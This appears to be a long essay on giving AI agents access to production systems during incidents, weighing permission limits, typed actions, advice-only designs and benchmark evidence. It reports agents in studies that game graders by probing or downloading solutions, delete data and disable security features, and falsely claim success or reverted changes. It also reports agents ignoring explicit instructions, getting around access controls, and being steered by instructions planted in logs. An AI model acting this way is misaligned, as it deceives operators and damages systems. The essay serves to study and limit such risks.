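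The size cap has a precedent in AWS's *Example IAM policies for Amazon EBS*, a set of sample permissions for its virtual disks. One policy lets a user create a volume only if it is encrypted and smaller than 20 gibibytes (about 21 gigabytes). Enlarging a volume is a separate operation, so the operator should test whether the provider checks the new size or the existing one. If the provider can't enforce the cap, a program between the agent and the provider must enforce it.

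The file-system permission is easy to forget, and a least-privilege setup that omits it can cause an outage. According to AWS's *modifyVolume*, a disk can often grow while the server is running, but the file system has to be extended before anything can use the new space. Without that permission, the agent could enlarge the disk at 3:01 and report success, and the database would still run out of space at about 8 a.m.

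Even a permitted action can cause trouble if the agent repeats it. AWS allows only four modifications to a volume in any 24 hours. Suppose the agent adds 10 gigabytes at 3, 4, 5 and 6 a.m., and each change finishes in time for the next. If the disk then fills at noon, neither the agent nor an engineer can enlarge it until 3 a.m. the next day. The policy should therefore set a minimum increase as well as a maximum size.

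This policy also removes the agent's permission to delete old log files, because the database's transaction logs might be in the same directory. The agent loses a quick fix, but it can still grow the disk to the cap. At 10 gigabytes an hour, that adds 40 hours, which is long enough for an engineer to deal with the reporting job that is filling the disk.

### Typed actions

A permission policy filters the commands an agent sends. A stricter design replaces those commands with typed actions. The agent chooses an operation from a fixed list and fills in the target and a few values, and trusted software carries it out.

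Google already does this in part, with an operations agent that chooses from a curated list of mitigations, such as moving traffic or adding capacity. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also want the underlying tools to be unable to take down production on their own, whether an agent or a tired engineer calls them.

Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, built and tested a version with seven actions:

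- restart a service;
- drain traffic away from a service;
- restore that traffic;
- cut off an unstable dependency;
- limit the rate of requests;
- change capacity;
- roll back a configuration.

He compares this to databases, which accept queries in a defined language and don't let programs write directly to memory. Each action has a declared recovery method: running it again, applying its exact inverse, or taking a compensating step. The list leaves out irreversible actions, which a person must authorise separately.

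The agent submits a plan made up of these actions. A small trusted program checks that the plan targets only services related to the fault, that it doesn't conflict with other repairs and that its preconditions still hold. If the plan fails a check, the program returns the reason, and the agent can revise the plan up to three times. Once a plan passes, the program carries it out and keeps a log so it can finish or reverse the work after a crash.

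Bindschaedler tested the system on Social Network, a demonstration application made up of ten services. In the largest test of different faults, he injected five kinds of fault into the running application, including crashed services, network failures and overloaded processors, and repeated each kind 20 times. The agent caused no harm in the 100 incidents. In a separate test on the same application, an agent with unrestricted command-line tools caused harm in 90% of 30 incidents, while an agent limited to typed actions caused none in another 30.

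In Bindschaedler's simulations of 100 incidents for each design, the unrestricted agent caused harm in 77%. Restricting it to typed actions reduced this to 24%, and adding a second agent to review the plans reduced it to 4%. Bindschaedler says the simulation deliberately assumed the worst about how disruption spreads, but 24% is a lot for a list of actions that contains no irreversible ones. In records from Alibaba's systems, he found one service that 74 others called directly. Restarting a service like that can disrupt many others before anybody can reverse the effect.

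The zero-harm result has several limits. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%, by the statistical method Bindschaedler uses for his smaller tests. Repeated faults in one small application are also hardly independent. Traffic was light, about 30 requests a second. The agents used GPT-4, a 2023 model. A newer model might cause less harm with unrestricted tools, which would shrink the advantage of typed actions. He also assumed that the agent makes mistakes but isn't malicious, and he excluded planted instructions.

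The definition of harm matters too. An action counted as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds, compared with the minute before the agent first acted. The injected fault could already be affecting the service during that minute, so an action could pass as harmless fairly easily. Lost data wouldn't count unless it also slowed the service or caused errors.

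Typed actions can also slow recovery. For services that don't receive outside traffic directly, an automatic restart took about 10 seconds and the agent took about 23, mostly because of the time the model took. For services that do, the restart took 75 seconds and the agent took 73. Bindschaedler presents the system mainly as a safety measure.

None of the seven actions would fix the shop's disk. An engineer would have to add "enlarge disk" to the list and specify which resources it locks and how to recover from it. Recovery would need a compensating step, because enlarging a disk has no simple inverse, whereas the existing action for changing capacity can be reversed by removing the servers the agent added. Every new action requires this extra work, but it makes somebody think about how to reverse the action before an agent first uses it.

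### Fewer permission prompts

Sandboxing also reduces how often the agent interrupts people. In its internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. The agent can change files in its working directory and connect to approved servers without asking. If it tries to go outside those limits, the user gets a prompt.

Supporters of sandboxing see fewer prompts as safer as well as more convenient, because people may read 16 requests more carefully than 100. But Anthropic's figure measures only the number of prompts, and the company describes the reduction as safe without reporting how many harmful actions occurred before and after.

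The figure may not apply to operations work. A coding agent mostly edits a working copy of the code, and engineers can usually restore an earlier version. An operations agent is useful largely because it changes live systems, so an operator can let it do less without asking. At the shop, the disk policy lets the agent enlarge one volume without asking. If it needs to do anything else at 3 a.m., it has to stop or wake the engineer.

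## The case for advice only, with recovery plans behind it

An advice-only agent needs an engineer for every repair, because its credentials don't let it change anything. Supporters think this is a smaller drawback than it seems. Engineers spend much of an incident working out what is wrong, such as which service failed first and what changed just before. An agent can do most of that with read access, and a wrong answer affects production only if a person acts on it.

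Salter (2026), in *My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool*, reports that Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs, an incident-response consultancy, favours read-only access for agents during incidents. Long considered an exception for low-risk cases, but she thinks write access powerful enough to be useful is probably also dangerous. She adds that incidents are confusing enough without having to unwind an agent's bizarre decision. Her rule is a little too sweeping, since permission to enlarge one disk up to a fixed size would help at 3 a.m. and could do little damage. It fits restarts and rollbacks better, because they can cause a new outage even when they fix the original one.

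### What a read-only agent can see

An investigating agent needs roughly the same data an engineer would check first. *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents* (Meesala, 2026) lists error rates, response times, recent logs, deployment history, configuration changes, database connections and queue lengths. Meesala built such an agent and tested it on a simulated application with injected faults, and it was sometimes confidently wrong.

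Each of Meesala's tools retrieves one specific kind of information, such as which versions of a service went live in the past 30 minutes. The agent has no general command line, and its credential should be just as limited. AWS advises customers to give its agent only read permissions.

If the agent can only give advice, an instruction that an attacker plants in a log can't change the servers directly. It can still lead the agent to recommend something harmful, and an agent that reads customer data can leak that data.

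Reading can also do some harm. A heavy query may slow a struggling database further, so it is safer to let the agent query a copy where one exists.

### From evidence to a suggested command

Google's AI Alert system intercepts an alert before it reaches the engineer. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it has about two minutes to query monitoring data, logs, change records and maps of which services depend on each other. It attaches what it finds to the alert, with links to the source data. A second system, Incident Hypothesis, then gives the engineer one credible lead on the cause and steps to verify it.

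Other tools investigate several possible causes at once. In an example from Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses*, specialised agents test different hypotheses in parallel and give each a confidence score. Meesala's agent also lists the evidence it couldn't get. In one sample report, the agent attributes a database overload to a change that cut the time a cache keeps its data from 300 seconds to 5. The share of requests the cache could answer fell from 96% to 42%, database load then rose to 92%, and checkout slowed three minutes later. The agent lists a detailed record of a failed checkout request as missing evidence.

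For the shop's disk, a ranked report might look like this:

| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against or missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A reporting job is writing temporary files | The job started at 9 p.m., and its folder has grown by 60 GB since | The agent couldn't read the job's own log |
| 2. Old log files are piling up | The log directory is large | It has grown by less than 1 GB since 9 p.m. |
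| 3. Orders have surged | None | Order numbers are normal for the hour |

Each entry would link to the graph or record behind it. Below the table, the agent would suggest a command to enlarge the disk by 200 gigabytes and a way to check that the database can use the new space. The engineer would open the links, confirm the disk's name in the cloud provider's own console and enter the command under her own login. If she pasted the command without making these checks, she would only be approving the agent's action, as she would with an approval gate.

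Ranking the possible causes of an incident is harder than collecting evidence. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, reports in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that the company's own model, Claude, is superhuman at reading logs and traces during incidents but still struggles to tell causation from correlation. Timing is weak evidence of cause at a company that releases software every few minutes, because some release will always have come just before the fault.

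Engineers often confirm the cause of a fault by changing something and seeing whether the fault goes away. A read-only agent can only suggest such a test, for example pausing a reporting job to see whether a disk stops filling. An engineer has to run it and report back, which makes a long diagnosis slower.

### The recovery plan

Keeping the agent away from production doesn't stop people from making mistakes there, including mistakes the agent suggested. Engineers at both Amazon and Meta have acted on bad advice from AI tools. Advice-only operators therefore rely on a recovery plan, which they should write before the incident. It has three main parts:

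- a recent backup, stored where the command can't reach it;
- a way to roll back each kind of change, such as returning to the previous software version;
- a restore that somebody has actually carried out and timed on a spare machine.

Suppose the engineer at the shop is inclined to follow a recommendation to delete the volume that looks unused. The recovery plan could require a fresh copy first, which would take two hours. She could then delete the volume at about 5 a.m., three hours before the database runs out of space. If the volume turned out to matter, the shop would lose only the changes the copy had missed instead of everything since 11 p.m. Enlarging the disk would still be better than deleting the volume.

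A company needs a recovery plan whether or not it has an agent, because people also delete the wrong volume by mistake. An approval gate for agents doesn't prevent an engineer's typing errors, but a tested restore can repair the damage whether an agent or an engineer caused it. This is one of the stronger arguments for the position, but it depends on the restore working, which many companies assume without having tried it.

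Rollback is also getting harder, because of what Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the Intervening Pull Request Problem. As AI tools write more code, companies release more changes, and dozens may go live between a faulty change and its discovery. Returning to the last good version removes all of them, possibly including a security fix. Google's answer is to put new code behind switches that can turn it off separately, and to have AI write a targeted patch when that isn't enough. An advice-only operator can use the switches easily, since a person can flip one in a single step. The patch is less convenient, because somebody has to review new code during an outage.

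### Google's 10% and 44%

Google publishes two results on how much time this kind of help saves. Both concern mean time to mitigate, the average time from the start of an incident until users stop being harmed. Google Cloud distinguishes this from mean time to repair, which runs until the full fix. For example, turning off a broken feature mitigates the incident before anyone has corrected the code.

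For the first result, Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Incident Hypothesis cut mean time to mitigate by 10% in A/B tests, which compare cases that get a new tool with similar cases that don't. An incident that would have lasted an hour would be six minutes shorter. This is the better of the two results because the tool only informs the engineer and the test had a comparison group.

The paper doesn't give the number of incidents, the margin of error, or whether Google assigned the tool by incident, engineer or team. These details matter because a few very long outages can change an average substantially. Incident Hypothesis also builds on AI Alert, so if the comparison group already had enriched alerts, 10% understates their combined effect.

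The second result is for Investigation Dashboards, which show the relevant graphs, past incidents and instructions on one screen and run more than a hundred automated checks written by product teams. Google credits them with a reduction of roughly 44% "for supported incidents". The paper doesn't specify the baseline, which may be earlier incidents or incidents the dashboards don't support. Teams tend to write automated checks for faults they already understand, so supported incidents could be easier to begin with.

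The dashboards also let engineers run repairs from the same screen, so some of the saving may come from faster repairs rather than better diagnosis. That makes 44% a poor estimate of what advice alone achieves. Google measured both results itself, on its own tools, and has published no data that would let outsiders check them.

How much time advice can save depends on how much of an incident is spent on diagnosis. If diagnosis takes a share *d* of the time to mitigate, and the agent shortens diagnosis by a share *s*, the total falls by *d* × *s*. If diagnosis takes 60% of the time and the agent halves it, the saving is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Even an instant, perfect diagnosis couldn't save more than 60%. Google's 10% would fit an agent that shortens diagnosis by a sixth in incidents with the same 60% share. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how much of the time goes on diagnosis, so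 the claim that it takes up most of the time is plausible but unmeasured here.

### Products that stop at a recommendation

AWS's DevOps Agent began as an advice-only product. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, it starts investigating when an alert arrives, analyses metrics, logs, code changes and deployment history, and proposes a cause and a mitigation plan. As of June 2026, AWS's security documentation stated that the agent's tools couldn't change any resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases. The agent also records each reasoning step in a journal that it can't alter afterwards.

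If customers do not turn on the agent's newer ability to make approved changes, it remains advice-only unless they connect their own tools that can make changes. AWS warns customers to make sure that any tools they connect are read-only.

New Relic, which sells monitoring software, takes a similar approach with an agent for Kubernetes, a system that manages clusters of servers. The agent runs more than 90 diagnostic checks and writes repair code for engineers to review and execute, according to DQ Channels' *New Relic Autopilot Kubernetes Agent targets complex cluster incidents*.

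*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how this works at AWS, where the team that runs the service behind Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, has an agent investigate its alarms. In the incident it recounts, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Within 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent had added a diagnosis to the ticket, along with the explanations it had rejected and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it and made the decision in one sentence. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, which supports the view that investigation needs little write access. The other 3.1% still need some control. This is one incident, chosen by the team that built the agent.

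Vendors claim much larger savings than Google's 10%. When AWS announced the product's general release in March 2026, it said trial customers had reported resolution times up to 75% shorter and 94% accuracy in finding the root cause. One of them, Western Governors University, resolved an incident in 28 minutes after estimating it would take two hours. The 75% is a best case, and the two hours is a guess at how long the incident would otherwise have taken. Datadog claims reductions of up to 95% for its own agent, which is also a best case.

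Accuracy claims depend heavily on which incidents the vendor counts. Audible, another customer quoted by AWS, gives 84%. At 94% the agent misdiagnoses about one incident in 17, and at 84% about one in six. On a set of 49 deliberately difficult cases, a single investigation by Resolve AI's specialised model found the cause 38.8% of the time, according to Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*. That figure also comes from a vendor. An on-call engineer should expect the agent to do worse on the incidents where she most wants help.

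A wrong diagnosis can do harm even when the agent can't act on it. Long warns that bad AI predictions hurt people's performance much more than good ones improve it. If so, an agent that is right most of the time could still lengthen incidents overall.

### Human speed, and a person who is awake

Engineers on Google's core infrastructure typically have a target of five minutes to acknowledge an alert, and then they have to read the diagnosis, check it and make the change. At the shop, the disk won't fill until about 8 a.m., so it doesn't matter whether the engineer acts at 3:05 or 3:30. If checkout were already failing, the shop would lose orders during those 25 minutes. In Bindschaedler's tests, an automatic restart of an internal service took about 10 seconds, which is faster than an engineer could wake up and respond.

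The number of incidents matters too. If each one takes an engineer 20 minutes with the agent's help, three in a night take an hour and twelve take four hours. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that Google must go beyond recommendations because it expects to produce code four times as fast and wants to hold the cost of operations steady. Their argument assumes incidents will grow roughly in step with code, which is a projection.

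Thoughtworks' *Decision models and the possibility of NoOps* describes a technology consultancy that started with advice only. From late 2024 it attached an AI-suggested response to every ticket its operators received, but they needed time to understand and adapt each suggestion, which limited how much work they could handle. By the third quarter of 2025 it was letting an agent respond first to low-risk requests, and it now wants people to watch the system without handling individual tasks. Thoughtworks builds such agents, so it stands to gain from this shift. It also found that once the agent went first, some reviewers might approve its output without checking it carefully, which is the problem advice-only operators are trying to avoid.

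### The dispute over keeping manual skills

An advice-only arrangement depends on the skill of the engineer who receives the advice. She has to recognise a wrong diagnosis and manage without the agent when it is down or cannot diagnose the problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this gets harder as automation improves, with examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

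Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and that they build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. An operator who mostly watches a machine therefore loses the skill to take over from it. The operator also needs time to form a picture of what the process is doing. Plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but an engineer woken by an alert starts without that picture. The first generation of supervisors can rely on skills they learned doing the work by hand, but later generations won't have those skills.

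With advice-only access, the engineer still makes every change and so keeps her skill at entering commands, but she loses her skill at diagnosis, which she needs to judge the agent. Bainbridge wrote that people following a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking the problem through. She added that if a person merely passes on a computer's instructions, the computer might as well operate the equipment directly.

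Bainbridge's remedies were a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. A software team could handle some incidents without the agent, or have engineers write down their own diagnosis before they read the agent's. On Google's 10% figure, working without the agent adds little time, since an incident that lasts 54 minutes with its help would last an hour without it. But a team of eight that handles one in ten of its 50 incidents a year unaided gets only five practice incidents, less than one per engineer, so it also needs drills with injected faults. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to step in. Drills can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended also teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems.

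Papapanagiotou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They call it counterproductive to preserve manual intervention skills artificially when those skills can't scale. They want engineers to set the limits on agents, check the data used to evaluate them and govern their behaviour. On this view, practising manual repairs takes time away from work on controls that would apply to every incident.

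Neither side offers measurements of software engineers. Google's view is convincing for routine repairs, which few people will need to do by hand if software does them reliably. It is less convincing for diagnosis, because Google's operations agent hands an incident to a person when it can't find the cause. People therefore get the hardest cases after less practice on easier ones. Google also evaluates its agents against incidents that human experts have verified, and those experts must be able to recognize a correct diagnosis.

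Google can let some manual skill go because a control program checks and limits what its agents do. An advice-only operator relies on its engineers' judgement instead, so it has to keep them in practice.

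## How often agents get operations work wrong

An agent's error rate affects how closely to supervise it, how tightly to restrict its credentials and how far to trust its advice. In 2026, several research groups tried to measure that rate by giving agents faults to repair or operations jobs to finish on test systems. Their results range from agents that repair about 2% of faults to agents that complete nearly 80% of their tasks perfectly. Some of that range comes from differences between the models, but the tests also differ in how many faults happen at once, how long the agent has and what counts as success.

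### Sixty faults in an hour

In most tests, a researcher injects one fault into a clean system and tells the agent to fix it. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead injected about 60 faults over an hour in each run, including faulty code releases, bad configuration changes and network failures. About six were active at any moment, and each lasted four to twelve minutes before the test software removed it. The tests used three demonstration applications, each with 11 to 41 services, running on live clusters with simulated users.

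Every two minutes, the agent received all the alerts so far, without a description of the incidents, and had 110 seconds to investigate and act. It could restart a service, roll it back, change its configuration or patch its code.

Each fault was worth up to three points. The agent earned one for linking the fault's alerts to an incident, another for naming the faulty service and what had gone wrong in it, and a third for repairing the fault while it was still active. Each point counted only if the agent had earned the ones before it. Tian and colleagues converted the total to a score out of 100.

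They compared ten methods. Nine used a language model, either Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna. The tenth, Runbook, followed a fixed table of rules with no model at all. These are some of the results, with each percentage a share of all the injected faults:

| Method | Model | Alerts linked | Cause located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
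| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

Keep-agent, which came first, gives the model a fairly small role. Ordinary software groups the alerts by fixed rules, and the model then proposes causes and repairs in a single call. Runbook, which uses no model, came second. Claude Code and Codex, in which the model chooses every step, did much worse. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

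When the agents did act, they usually changed the right service but applied a remedy that didn't work. ReAct, a standard design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, made 46 changes when run with Kimi K2.5, and 44 of them were attempts to fix faults that it never repaired. About a fifth of its changes also touched services that the incident could not have affected.

Tian and colleagues also compared the harm to users under each method with the harm when nobody did anything. With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine methods left users worse off than no action, by 50% in the worst case. Small differences on this measure mean little, though, because noise alone made one method that never changed the system come out 7% better than no action.

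### The right cause and a late repair

In one run, Claude Code faced a bad image tag, a wrong label for the software version that a service should load, which required rolling the service back. The agent identified the right service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the test's policy software rejected. It started the rollback at minute 52. The test software removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect, so the agent got no credit for a repair. In another run, Keep-agent met the same kind of fault and rolled the service back about three minutes after it began. The service recovered within five minutes.

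Real faults don't usually disappear on a schedule, so a company would have welcomed the rollback at minute 52. The result that the test counts as a failure would have been a longer outage in production. But the agent would also have made the two useless configuration changes on a live system, and somebody would have had to find and reverse them.

This gap between diagnosis and repair is some evidence for the advice-only role. Keep-agent located nearly half the causes but repaired almost nothing, so an engineer who chose the remedy from its diagnosis might have done much better. But the gap depends heavily on the load. When Tian and colleagues gave ReAct only five faults and left each one active until the end of the run, it repaired 50% of them, although it correctly located only 20%. It repaired 18% with ten faults and 0.6% with about sixty. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so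 the number of faults may not explain the whole decline.

An agent can therefore repair more faults than it correctly diagnoses. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, found the same on a larger scale. They gave Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, a series of 200 incidents one at a time, some with several faults. It diagnosed 72.3% correctly, repaired 78.2% and did both in 62.7%. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

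| | Repaired | Not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 62.7% | 9.6% |
| Wrong or incomplete diagnosis | 15.5% | 12.2% |

The agent repaired 87% of the incidents it diagnosed correctly. It also repaired 56% of those it diagnosed wrongly or incompletely, presumably because a restart or rollback can clear a fault even when nobody understands it.

These results complicate the case for advice only. In quiet conditions, an engineer would receive a wrong or incomplete diagnosis in 28% of incidents, and the agent would have fixed more than half of those if it had been allowed to act. The engineer might also have tried a restart on instinct, and a fault that goes away without an explanation may well come back. In crowded conditions, the agent's repairs rarely work, so it is mainly useful for diagnosis, but even the best method located fewer than half the causes.

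Operators often try to improve an agent by giving it records of past incidents. In one version of their experiment, Li and colleagues let the agent search summaries of its earlier work and choose the relevant ones. The share of incidents it both diagnosed and repaired fell from 62.7% to 31.8%. The agent tended to settle on the first past case that looked similar and keep pursuing it after the evidence pointed elsewhere. Short, tested playbooks worked better than raw records, but they raised the share only from 62.7% to 65.4%.

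### Repairs that look finished

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on single jobs. The study paired five coding agents with various models to make 18 configurations, and gave each three attempts at 12 tasks. The tasks included restoring power to a server remotely, repairing a database and setting up a distributed storage system. Agents had full administrator rights and usually 30 minutes. Programs then checked the results, giving more weight to the checks that most agents failed.

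Average scores ranged from 45.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenCode to 89.2% for Fable 5 in Claude Code. Fable 5 achieved a perfect result in 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%) and left something wrong or unfinished in the other eight.

Not all of those failures would matter much. Across all configurations, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would survive a restart, and 38.9% of those on whether the agent had cleaned up. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, and in one of them agents almost always failed to remove a marker showing that the incident was still open, which is untidy but doesn't cause an outage. A repair that disappears at the next restart is worse, because the fault may return weeks later when nobody remembers the original incident.

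Investigation can itself destroy data. In one task, the agent had to recover a database from its write-ahead log, a file of recent changes not yet merged into the main database file. Opening the database can trigger that merge and discard the pages needed for the recovery. In 13 of the 18 configurations, the agent made at least one attempt in which it opened the database before copying the log. An instruction to "only look" wouldn't have prevented this, so an advice-only operator should give the agent a copy of damaged data, or access that the storage system itself makes read-only.

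Agents are also poor judges of whether they have finished. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had Claude Code deploy 11 applications from their source code. Working alone, the agent declared all 11 deployments successful, but only four passed an outside test with simulated users. When a second agent wrote the health checks and sent failed deployments back, all 11 passed, although the average time rose from 46 minutes to 107. These were new deployments rather than emergency repairs, but an operator would still be unwise to let the agent that made a change decide alone whether it worked.

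### Why 27 flagged commands are not an error rate

Gao and colleagues also looked for dangerous actions in the agents' logs. They had logs from 515 attempts, containing 16,511 commands, and used a language model to judge suspicious ones. It flagged 27:

- 22 probed the test's own grading system;
- 3 destroyed files, for example by deleting live copies of data in a database cluster;
- 2 switched off a security feature across a whole storage cluster to get around a problem with one of its rules.

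Dividing 27 by 16,511 gives 0.16%, which is not a reliable estimate of how often agents' commands are dangerous. The team had logs for 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts, and coverage was very uneven, with only one log from one configuration. The record contains only the commands that the reviewing model flagged, so the number it examined and cleared is unknown. The model may also have missed some dangerous commands.

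The share of commands that are destructive is a poor measure in any case, because most of an agent's commands are presumably harmless reads. An agent that runs more reads before it deletes the wrong data gets a lower rate for the same damage. Three destructive commands in 515 attempts would be about 0.6% per attempt, but these tasks differ in how likely they are to lead an agent to delete anything. A count also gives equal weight to one lost file and a wiped server.

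Nineteen of the 22 probes came from the database recovery task. Most only listed directories or tests, but one configuration ran the grading script and another downloaded the published solution twice. Gao and colleagues kept these attempts in the results, so some scores may be slightly too high. The probes have no direct equivalent in production, where there is no grading system to find, but they show that agents look for help outside the task when they are stuck, as Microsoft's agent did when it found an outside website to read a screenshot.

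### When the instruction is vague

An agent that is good at repairs can still change the wrong thing if the instruction is unclear. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with 69 kinds of operations job, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour.

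The researchers began with a complete instruction for each job and varied it in three ways. The intended action had four levels of clarity, and so did the target, which ranged from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that could match several objects. They also varied the blast radius, with one version of the job on a contained system and another on a shared or production system. This gave 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 instructions per job, or 2,208 in all. The system and the correct action stayed the same throughout, so any difference in behaviour came from the wording.

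The agents worked without approval prompts in isolated containers. Afterwards, a program compared the system with its original state. It counted an overreach if the agent had changed the wrong object or done something broader or more destructive than the job required.

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. The agents overreached in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's summary gives 55.8% to 67.8% "of runs", but that range excludes runs in which the agent asked a question, refused or stopped without changing anything.

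Neither range predicts how often an agent would overreach at work, because only one of the 32 instructions for each job was fully clear. The comparison between instructions is more useful. This table gives the share of runs with a correct result and no overreach, among runs in which the agent acted:

| What varied | Clearest or most contained version | Vaguest or widest version |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% | 8.6% |
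| Intended action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Blast radius | 42.4% | 43.0% |

Naming the exact target reduced overreach far more than anything else. Even then, agents that acted did more than the job required in 31.4% of runs, although the intended action was still vague in most of those. Agents acted about as often on shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%), so an operator can't assume that the word "production" makes an agent more careful.

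The shop's alert is underspecified in this way. It names the database whose disk is filling up, but not the files or volumes the agent may change to free space.

The type of job also mattered. Agents did more than necessary in 14% to 38% of runs on jobs such as changing code or managing releases, 60% on deployment and traffic, and 77% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Ji and colleagues treat the 77% figure as a trend rather than a precise estimate. They attribute the higher rates to shared controls, since an edit to a routing rule or an alert setting can affect much more than the service named in the request. The jobs with these higher rates are the ones an incident agent does most often.

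They recommend choosing an agent with a built-in way to ask the user a question, but their results only weakly support this. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex tool and 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, yet it overreached about equally often, in 32.6% and 32.2% of runs. When an agent stops, asking a question is more useful than saying nothing, but asking more often apparently didn't reduce overreach.

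More cautious models weren't more accurate when they acted. DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode acted in 83% of runs and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code in only 48%, but each overreached in about 56% of the runs in which it acted. Haiku did less damage because it stopped more often, but it also finished fewer jobs correctly. The researchers didn't test the paper's other suggestions, such as training models to hold back and blocking dangerous operations in the operating system.

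### Failures that users reported

Clear instructions don't always work. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) studied complaints from people who use coding assistants for ordinary work. It started with 16,586 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 projects, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of them as safety failures.

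They sorted the failures into 33 types, and a single report could belong to several. The most common were:

- breaking an explicit instruction or constraint (221 reports);
- destroying data, code or system files without permission (134);
- getting around access controls (100);
- losing track of earlier instructions or of the state of the work (89);
- claiming to have done something without evidence of having done it (86).

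In one report, a developer was patching a live system and told the agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code". The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system wouldn't start. The agent then claimed to have reversed the change, but the change was still there. An engineer who believed the agent would have looked for the fault elsewhere.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures, about 60%, high or critical. People are more likely to report a deleted database than a clumsy edit, so that share may not hold for agents' mistakes in general. The reports can't be used to calculate an error rate either, because nobody knows how many sessions went well or how many failures went unreported. Many of the reports concern a developer's own machine rather than a production system.

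The study is better evidence about the kinds of mistakes to expect. Four in ten reports involve an agent that broke an instruction, which supports enforcing limits through permissions instead of prompts. But 100 reports describe agents getting around access controls, so some of those limits may fail too.

### What is missing from the evidence

These results may already be out of date. Tian and colleagues chose two inexpensive models and say that neither is the most capable available. Li and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6, which came 16th of the 18 configurations in InfraBench with 52.6%, while Fable 5 scored 89.2% in the same coding agent. Current models would probably do better on the other tests too, but it is less clear that they would overreach less. The study of vague instructions used none of the strongest models, and an agent that completes more jobs may also complete more that it should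 not have done.

The test systems are also artificial, which could make agents look better or worse than they would on real ones. The test applications are small and public, so a model may have seen their code in training. Real systems are larger, with undocumented dependencies and data that nobody can recreate. On the other hand, an agent at work can usually ask a colleague, and it rarely faces sixty faults in an hour.

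Rare disasters are the hardest to measure. If a configuration destroyed nothing in its 36 attempts at InfraBench, its true rate of destruction could still be as high as 8%, at the 95% confidence level and assuming independent attempts. To show that an agent destroys data in fewer than one incident in 1,000, an operator would need about 3,000 incidents with no such loss. All the tests described here are far smaller than that.

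Large operators could use their own records to show how often agents get operations work wrong. Google reports that its agents have handled thousands of incidents, but doesn't say what share they got wrong.

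## Whether engineers catch the agent's mistakes

Full supervision and the advice-only role both rely on an engineer to recognise a bad proposal and either deny it at the approval gate or decide not to run the suggested command. Suppose 20 in every 100 proposals are wrong. If the engineer rejects 90% of the wrong ones, two still go ahead, compared with eight if she rejects 60%.

There is much less evidence about how often engineers reject agents' bad proposals than about how often agents make them. The participants in the closest controlled test were not engineers.

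### A simulated day with seven bad actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 adults in the United States supervise an AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The assistant handled email, arranged a trip to the airport and dealt with the paperwork afterwards. The stated tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

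Yan excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The session took about 11 minutes, and the assistant touched no real accounts.

Each participant worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Per-action approval:** the participant approved or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** a language model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
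- **User-written rules:** before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which were spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
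| User-written rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

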